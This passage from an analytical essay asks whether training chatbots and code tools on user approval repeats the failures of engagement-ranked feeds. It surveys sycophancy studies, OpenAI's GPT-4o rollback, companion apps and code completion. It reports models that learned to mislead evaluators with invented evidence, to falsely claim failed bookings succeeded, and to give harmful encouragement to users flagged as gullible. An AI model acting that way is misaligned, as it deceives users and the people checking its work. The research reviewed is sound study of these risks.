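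Other commentators compare the business strategies. Kevin Systrom, a co-founder of Instagram, complained in 2025 that chatbots end their answers with questions to raise engagement, according to Slashdot's *AI Chatbots Are 'Juicing Engagement' Instead of Being Useful, Instagram Co-founder Warns*. He likened this to the tactics social media companies had used to grow. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026), on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, argues that the stakes are higher this time because people will use AI to make diagnoses and write laws as well as to communicate. Higher stakes are a reason to care about the outcome, but they don't make AI more likely to repeat the history of social media.

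Those who doubt the comparison have written less. *Outrage for groups, adoration for individuals* (2026), a blog post, argues that attention works very differently on social media and in conversations with chatbots. Outrage flourishes on social media because it holds groups together, while a person in what feels like a private conversation prefers to be adored. This is a good argument against expecting chatbots to become angry, but it doesn't dispute the underlying mechanism, since the post also assumes that companies select for whatever keeps people's attention. An opinion piece in the Miami Herald responds to the objection that a conversational tool isn't a social network by arguing that the problem is the business model, not the technology. If Kleinberg and his co-authors are right, that answer is too narrow, because a developer that sells no advertisements could still mistake what people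 pick for what benefits them.

The strongest objection is that the feed's record is mixed. People regret a minority of their sessions and feel only slightly better after quitting. If the precedent holds, generators trained on picks should be useful in most respects but go wrong in particular kinds of use. Li and colleagues found that the same amount of social media use went with better mood in some adolescents and worse mood in others, so an average close to zero can hide people whom a system harms.

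### Predictions that could fail

To test the comparison, we need a measure of the gap that works for generators. We can compare two versions of a generator, one trained on picks and one not. The gap is the percentage of the time people prefer the trained version's answer when they first see it, minus the percentage of the time the same people prefer it a week later, when they know how the answer turned out. Five predictions follow from the precedent.

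1. Quick picks produce a larger gap than considered ones. Researchers could give one random group of raters ten seconds per comparison and another as long as they like, then train a copy of the generator on each group's picks. If the copy trained on quick picks did as well a week later, the prediction would be wrong.

2. The gap is larger where people can't check the result. It should be wide for advice about a quarrel and narrow for code that has to pass good tests. An equally wide gap for such code would refute this, and would also suggest that having a task protects users less than it seems to.

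3. Acceptance rates don't reveal the gap. When a new version makes people worse off by their later judgement, they should go on accepting its proposals as often as before, or more often. If acceptance reliably fell whenever later judgements did, developers could rely on their own logs, and the main lesson of feeds wouldn't apply.

4. Stronger training on the same picks eventually widens the gap. As in the model of moreishness, later judgements should improve at first and then decline while the immediate pick rate keeps rising. The prediction fails if both measures rise together across the range of settings that developers use.

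5. People reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions. This is Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, and it gives the sharpest test of whether paid raters are safer than users. It would be wrong if raters who judged answers to strangers' questions rewarded agreement just as much.

People who give a thumbs-up in a product usually do so quickly, and usually they asked the question themselves. Product data alone therefore can't test the first and fifth predictions separately, but an experiment could if it independently varied the time limit and who wrote the question.

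## What happens in experiments when a language model is trained on people's approval?

If feeds are a fair precedent, people should sometimes choose answers that serve them badly, and training on those choices should make such answers more common. Researchers have studied both predictions, as well as how such answers affect readers. Their experiments test the predictions only in part, because most used small models, simulated users or single conversations, and none of those discussed here asked people to judge an answer again a week later.

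### How often people pick the agreeable answer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people favored answers that agreed with the user. They used 15,000 pairs of answers from data that the AI company Anthropic had used to train its models. In each pair, a person had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs, and a regression estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of being picked. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be picked.

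Six points is slightly more than the 55-to-45 lean in the earlier example of styles A and B. At the same training strength ($k = 10$), a style that people pick 56% of the time would grow from half of all proposals to 92%. But that calculation assumes the answers are otherwise equal. When the user is wrong, an answer can't both agree with the user and be true, so the outcome depends on whether people reward agreement or truth more.

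Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception, and the researchers compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to a truthful one that disagreed. They scored both with the preference model (another name for a reward model) behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023. The agreeing answer scored higher than a short correction with no explanation 95% of the time. This was an uneven comparison, because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

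Crowd-workers also usually picked the explained correction, but they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These workers didn't hold the misconceptions, so answers that agreed with the misconceptions weren't flattering them. They had no internet access, and on hard questions they couldn't tell which answer was right.

Using the preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers generated up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score, the answers went along with users' factual mistakes less often. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to praise arguments that the user said they liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Some sycophancy was present before the reinforcement learning began, so people's choices can't be the only cause.

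A model may also agree with a user because the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate warranted agreement from the other kind. The researchers, who worked at Meta, had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. On test examples, its verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of human experts about 92% of the time. They applied it to three datasets of human picks:

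- HH-RLHF, from which Sharma's pairs also came, in which crowd-workers judged answers as if they had asked the questions
- Chatbot Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer
- Community Alignment, in which people from five countries compared answers chosen to bring out differences in values

| Dataset | Picked answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Picked answer agreed less | Difference |
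|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The paper calls this preference weak, but leaving out ties makes it look stronger. When one answer agreed more than the other, people picked it 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Training can magnify preferences of this size, so the small average is not very reassuring.

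More reassuringly, people often favoured agreement where it was deserved. On valid factual claims, the difference in favour of agreement was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Even deserved agreement carries some risk, since a model trained on it may learn to agree whether or not a claim is valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't test this by training a model on these choices.

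The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward agreement more when they asked the question themselves. But the datasets also differ in topics, instructions and models. Across all claims, the crowd-workers playing users favoured agreement slightly more than the real users did.

### More approval, hardly more right answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and then paid people to check the models' output. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to check a program the model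 had written, and they could run it on their own tests. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct.

The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and the other with a reward model built from people's judgments of this particular task. They had too little human data on programs, so they rewarded any program that passed its two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts nearly as strongly (0.59) as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

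| | Questions, trained on Arena votes | Questions, trained on task judgments | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the question-answering model was trained on task judgments, evaluators judged its answers less accurately than chance. They weren't careless, since they earned more for correct verdicts and spent at least as long on the trained models' work as on the untrained models'.

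Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, an evaluator believed a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. The model's faulty programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on tests. The programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

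The evaluators approved answers that looked right to them, so training made the model better at producing answers that looked right. This isn't sycophancy, because the evaluators had expressed no view for the model to agree with, and it isn't a case of weak self-control. The closest parallel in feeds is the misleading thumbnail, which got clicks until YouTube began to count watch time.

When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, correctness rose and the model misled people far less often. That fits the prediction that the gap should be narrow for code that has to pass good tests, because the two simple tests were not good ones. The models were small by today's standards, at about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits made the evaluators' job harder. Still, the evaluators were paid to be right and had three minutes per answer, which is more attention than most answers get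 from the people who rate them in products.

Developers can also have a language model rate answers using written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write criteria for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on criteria that favoured each value or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, copies trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for copies trained to favour the opposites. This gap grew with training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. However, the researchers had chosen the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and training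 on randomly drawn values made inappropriate agreement more common in some cases and less common in others. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant criteria can reward flattery, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote the chatbot's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers, and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models was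 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 11.9 when the user's message expressed sadness.

Two of the models also went through the same training with cold, blunt answers. The changes in their error rates ranged from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 3, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the result. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the change. *Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026.

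Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train their models on people's choices or reward them for errors, which makes the finding more awkward for developers who do train on choices. If raters like a warm tone, training on their choices may introduce mistakes that none of them would have approved.

### Learning which users will reward bad advice

Users' ratings are free, so developers have a reason to train on them instead of paying people to compare answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users, and their simulated reactions became thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on these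 ratings and ran another round. They note that platforms retrain their feeds in much the same way.

The researchers chose situations in which they expected approval and good advice to conflict. Some users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, and some asked whether they should. Others asked about politics or wanted to book a trip. The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see that and gave poor ratings when they heard about an error.

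Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging harmful plans and agreeing with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it told users that the booking had gone through or asked whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. This is not very surprising, because the simulated users rewarded these responses.

A more worrying result is that the model learned which users to target. In one version of the therapy conversations, 98% of users rewarded good advice and only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. Background notes on the 2% contained hints that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The trained model used those hints to give these users harmful encouragement, and it treated everyone else normally.

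A developer could easily overlook this manipulation. If a model misbehaves with only 2% of users, a check of 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of missing all of them ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$). The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the manipulation. Using another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, though the chatbot sometimes then learned subtler ways to manipulate users.

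The experiment can't show how often real people reward harmful advice, or whether those who do are as easy to identify as the background notes made them. Williams and colleagues reply that the 2% result makes the first question less important, because a few such people are enough. That seems right, but it makes the second question more important, because the model can't single out vulnerable users if nothing in its input distinguishes them from everyone else.

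Whole audiences can also differ in what they reward. In the experiment by Törnberg and colleagues, copies of a model diverged when they were trained on feedback from mostly Democratic or mostly Republican audiences, and how far they diverged depended heavily on how the feedback was collected. With a very small model, the two copies gave different answers to 20.6% of new political questions when 10 simulated users rated each training question, and to 32.9% when 50 did. The users' opinions were no more extreme in the second case, but there was more feedback pointing the same way.

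When the researchers replaced some or all of each copy's feedback with feedback from the general population, the copies stayed closer together. They disagreed on 31.9% of questions with separate audiences, 16.9% when half the feedback was shared, and 3.8% when all of it was. Each figure comes from a single training run, but disagreement fell with each increase in shared feedback.

Models can drift apart in this way only if people with different politics use different models. In a companion experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. Törnberg and colleagues put both findings into a simulation with 5,000 users and four models that started nearly alike. Models that began slightly to the left or right attracted users with similar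 politics, learned from them and moved further in the same direction. This happened only when users were sensitive enough to small political differences and training was strong enough. No experiment has yet shown that people switch models in response to the differences such training creates.

### What agreeable advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; later version published in *Science*, 2026) comes closest to the central finding about feeds, because it measured both what people preferred and how it affected them. The researchers first tested how readily 11 models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of the chosen posts, the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models said the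 poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read either an answer that endorsed what they had done or one that didn't. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two versions of the chatbot, one adjusted to take the user's side about as often as commercial models did and the other to do so less often. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version on seven-point scales.

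| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. A developer choosing between the versions by participants' ratings, or by how many planned to return, would have kept the one that made them less inclined to apologize. The sycophantic answers referred to the other person less often and contained less about that person's perspective, which may explain part of this effect.

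This looks like the feed problem, but it is harder to fix. On Twitter, users said they didn't want the political posts that the ranking picked for them, so a survey could have corrected the ranking. Here, people also favour the wrong version when surveyed, so a developer who switched from thumbs-ups to asking how good the answer was would get the same result. People might recognise the harm only later, once they knew how the quarrel had turned out, but Cheng and colleagues asked their questions straight after the conversation.

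The experiment also relies on the researchers' view of what is good for people. For the imagined conflicts, they had the forum's verdict that the user was at fault. For the real conflicts, they had only one side of the story and had deliberately asked for ambiguous cases. Some participants may have owed nobody an apology, and a chatbot that talked them out of making one may have helped them. But the chatbot couldn't tell those people from the rest and took every participant's side, so the shift can't reflect good judgment about who was right. The experiment also measured intentions, so it doesn't show how many participants later failed to make up with someone.

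### Tact or deference?

Some answers that researchers count as sycophantic may just be tactful. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, argue that common measures of social sycophancy, which count validation, praise and indirect wording as signs of it, also penalize what psychologists call conversational receptiveness. A receptive speaker shows that they understand the other person's view but may still disagree with it. Earlier research found that this makes people more willing to listen and keeps arguments from escalating.

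To test the overlap between receptiveness and sycophancy, researchers had a language model rewrite the top human comments from the same Reddit forum to sound more receptive. The rewritten comments kept the original verdict, that the poster was in the wrong, 97.9% of the time, yet they got much higher sycophancy scores.

Two hundred people then compared original replies with receptive versions. They rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. For model-written replies, which were more tactful to begin with, the difference was 0.13 points. People who agreed that the author was at fault liked the receptive versions of the human comments at least as much as other raters did. Picking a kind answer can therefore be a good choice, and a developer who trained against everything these measures flag might produce a chatbot that people stop listening to.

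The objection applies less to Cheng and colleagues' study. They counted explicit approval of what the user had done, which is a matter of substance, and their experiments compared answers that reached different conclusions about it. Isley and colleagues treat the study as evidence about deference. Their results do weaken the 51% figure, though, because they suggest that a model that disagrees with Reddit isn't necessarily flattering anyone. Even when both the top comment and a model blamed the post's author, participants judged that the author was not in the wrong in 27% of their ratings.

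Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measured sycophancy and found no study that examined how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic answers. They suggest a more modest name, such as "agreeableness bias", for results obtained without human participants. The two experiments just described partly address this gap, but Isley's participants read replies to strangers, and Cheng's used an experimental chatbot only once.

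Isley and colleagues propose a measure of deference that ignores tone and doesn't need a correct answer. They describe each quarrel to a model twice, once as the user's own story and once as a neutral account of somebody else's, and compare how much blame the model assigns. If $p$ is the share of cases in which the author gets less blame when telling the story, and $m$ the share in which the author gets more, the score is

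$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-m}{2} .$$

A score of 0.5 means that a model moves blame in the user's favour as often as against. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, three commercial models from 2026, scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout, an openly available model from 2025, scored 0.56, which means it moved blame in the user's favour 12 percentage points more often than against. On this test, some recent models don't defer to the user.

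Telling the models to be more receptive was enough to worsen their good scores. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.54, which resembles the effect of warmth training. When the model instead wrote its answer first and then revised only the tone, it became more receptive and its score hardly changed.

Giving a model information about the user can also make it deferential again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message designed to invite undeserved agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person who had supposedly written it. The models included GPT-4o and more recent ones such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. Without the profile, the models agreed inappropriately in 0.2% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. Adding the profile raised the rate for every model. The increase averaged 7 percentage points,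 but was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate.

The people in these profiles were invented, so the figures don't measure how often real users get undeserved agreement. They give some support to Li and colleagues' worry about chatbots with memory, since the models agreed with users more when they had information about them. The very low rates for some models suggest that developers can train sycophancy out to a large extent, and they have had good reason to try since OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 for flattering users. But a finished model may do well on these tests because its other training signals counteract the sycophancy that training on people's choices alone would produce.

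## What has happened in products whose generators learn from users' picks?

Companies seldom publish what happens after they train a product on users' picks. OpenAI did so in 2025 because an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, had gone wrong in public. The company finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. It published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

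### A flattering model that passed its tests

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that measure whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI thinks that the changes looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

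A modest change in weights can have this effect when two reward signals favour different answers. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, while thumbs-ups score the flattering one 0.30 higher. If thumbs-ups make up 30% of the total reward, the frank answer's overall score is higher by 0.7 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.05. If they make up 45%, it is lower by 0.025. If a model starts by giving both answers equally often, strong training ($k = 100$ in the earlier formula) would lead it to give the frank answer 99% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second.

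Before launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good, including those for the model's behaviour. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who spend time talking to each new version thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. None of the required checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' reactions over the experts' impressions and launched the model.

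*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, covers whether users came back more often, which neither of the accounts above mentions. It is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested several candidates, and the winner was known internally as HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Retention had looked like a better guide than session length in the experiments on feeds, but in OpenAI's test it favoured the same version that people's picks did. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either effect or the length of the test.

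Complaints began as soon as everyone had the update. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and spent Monday and part of Tuesday restoring an earlier version.

This fits the prediction that acceptance rates don't reveal the gap between what people pick and what they later endorse. But many users objected within two days, much sooner than the precedent of feeds would suggest. People who complain online aren't a random sample, and those who had liked HH in the test may have gone on liking it. OpenAI would have had to ask the same people again to find out, and neither account reports that it did. It's also unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs-ups, because the update changed several things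 at once.

### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let more users try updates before launch, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI's were overdue. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that a real solution would require bigger changes to how developers train models.

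The rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept that version because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

GPT-4o had been learning from users' picks long before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a method known inside OpenAI as "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their preferences. People who worked on early versions said this brought little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But those versions did far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and ChatGPT's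 daily users increased so sharply that one person who worked on them called it a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

Approval rose a lot while measured ability hardly changed, much as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. This evidence is weaker because it comes from unnamed employees and because the internal tests may have missed real improvements in everyday writing or conversation.

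In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for, and it introduced reminders to take a break. It said it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. In January 2026, when it announced plans for advertising, OpenAI repeated that it does not optimize for time spent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also said advertisements would not influence answers.

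A company could keep all these promises and still release another HH, because HH won on return visits, not time spent. OpenAI had some evidence that return visits don't always mean users are benefiting. With researchers at MIT, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or unhappy people may use it more, but it does show that people can use it often without doing well.

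OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Evaluators hired by Surge AI, which sells human ratings of AI output, found some degree of sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's. Many users disliked the change, and Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, according to the Journal, Altman told staff to make "better use of user signals" and said the company should, for example, be at the top of LM Arena. OpenAI says that it had already adjusted its training after the trouble in the spring to keep users' feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review.

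OpenAI withdrew a version that had raised return visits, which suggests that it had misread its users rather than simply wanted their attention. But the public complaints also threatened its reputation. Misreading explains the launch fairly well, but commercial pressure better explains why OpenAI was again pursuing more daily users a few months later, in the autumn.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, a small group of devoted users begged it not to. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had taken users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account in two later models, and now lets people choose how warm the chatbot sounds. A setting like this helps people who know what they want from a conversation, but not someone who picks a warmer tone without noticing that the chatbot then corrects her less often. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained did correct users less often.

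### What users say about flattery

Some users notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. People described testing the chatbot with business ideas they knew were bad, asking the same question with a different slant, or giving the same prompt to a rival chatbot. To get franker answers, some asked questions that didn't hint at the reply they hoped for, and others told the chatbot to challenge their reasoning.

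One person was sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept saying so, then abandoned it after discovering that the chatbot flattered everyone. A thumbs-up can't record this kind of delayed regret. Other people, who were coping with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem, credited ChatGPT's affirming answers with helping them through a crisis, and some compared the answers to a therapist's unconditional acceptance.

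The researchers estimate that about 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy, 10.0% expressed positive ones, and 8.0% concerned instructions for reducing it. They searched for posts containing terms related to sycophancy and then counted words from fixed lists, so the similar shares of negative and positive feelings don't show how ChatGPT's users as a whole feel. People who never notice the flattery also have nothing to post about, so the forum overrepresents people who can defend themselves against it.

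### Chatbots selected for return visits

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, adopted engagement as a goal earlier and more openly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Chai Research trained a reward model on signs of engagement in its app's logs, such as whether the user kept talking or asked for a different reply. For each message, the chatbot generated several candidate replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The generator's parameters didn't have to change, so in this respect the product worked like a feed choosing from a handful of posts.

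In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. The researchers measured nothing that could distinguish a better companion from one that was just harder to stop using. The higher retention is only weak evidence of a better companion, since some users may have returned out of habit. The researchers proposed retraining the generator itself on new conversations, and *CharacterFlywheel* later did something similar on a larger scale.

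De Freitas and co-authors came closer to separating the two in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which looked at what six popular companion apps did when a user said goodbye. In more than a third of cases the chatbot tried to delay the user, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting that it had something more to say. In experiments with American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the increase, and people who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to leave the app for good. This closely resembles moreishness, but users can recognize a chatbot's attempt to keep them more easily than a well-chosen next video, because the attempt is a sentence addressed to them. The study can't show that training on engagement produced these replies, because the companies haven't disclosed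 what they reward and a developer could have written such behaviour into the chatbot's instructions.

OpenAI's staff had seen the risk early. In 2020, the companion app Replika built its chatbots on an OpenAI model. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back had been foreseen.

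Regulators have so far obtained little detail about training. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they earn money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they measure harm. The replies go to the agency, not the public. An early draft of California's companion chatbot law would have banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, a known way of forming habits. The version the governor signed in October 2025 dropped the ban and instead requires, among other things, that known minors get a reminder to take a break at least every three hours.

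Court cases may produce more evidence. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, arguing that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that lead people to trust it when they shouldn't (Hindustan Times, *Eight US states sue OpenAI*). The states also allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions and helped users plan violence. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that many of the claims resemble those that Meta settled in August over its social media services. No court has ruled on the new allegations, and cause will probably be hard to establish. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but some people with these conditions would have used ChatGPT however its developers had trained it.

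### Code that programmers accept or ignore

Code completion should be a favourable case for learning from users' picks, because programmers can check the code they accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the company Cursor trains its Tab model on the suggestions users accept and reject. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day, so this feedback accumulated quickly.

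Cursor wanted the model to stay silent when it had nothing useful to offer. In the simplified version it published, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence earns nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. A feed ranked by engagement has no equivalent of this rule, since it always has a next post to show. Cursor collected reactions to the latest version of the model, trained on them and released the next version within about two hours. Frequent releases matter because this type of training needs reactions to what the current model proposes.

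The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers did the same amount of work, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and were interrupted about a fifth less often. If a feed trained on engagement had achieved the same result, it would have shown people fewer posts they didn't want.

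Acceptance doesn't show whether the code was good. Suppose programmers accept one kind of suggestion 50% of the time but later delete half of what they accept, and accept another kind 40% of the time and keep nearly all of it. The simple reward is higher for the first kind, at 0.25 against 0.15, even though only 25% of those suggestions survive and almost 40% of the second kind do. Cursor says its real reward also accounts for the length of a suggestion, but it published no figures on how much accepted code remained an hour or a month later.

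GitHub, which makes a rival tool called Copilot, has studied how much accepted code programmers keep. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler et al., 2022) compared usage logs with a survey of Copilot users. How often users accepted suggestions was a better predictor of how productive they felt than how much of the accepted code remained after up to ten minutes. This supports using acceptance to measure satisfaction, but people can misjudge their own productivity. In early 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, timed 16 experienced programmers working on their own projects. The programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools did much more than complete lines and are now out of date, so the result is mainly a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

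GitHub no longer relies on acceptance alone. When it announced a new completion model in October 2025, it said that optimizing for the acceptance rate can favour many short, simple suggestions, and it also counted the characters that programmers accepted and then kept. These rose by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, which fits the prediction that the gap is narrow for checkable work. But an earlier version learned to increase its reward by adding too many comments to the code, and GitHub had to curb this. Comments don't affect whether a program runs, so this fault arose in a part of the work that tests don't check.

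Ten minutes is also a short time over which to judge a line of code. Even longer survival can mislead, because a completion with a security flaw can pass its tests and stay in a program for years, and its survival would still count in its favour. The evidence suggests that acceptance is a fairly good signal of whether code was worth suggesting, but a poor signal of whether it was worth keeping.

### Pictures that win comparisons

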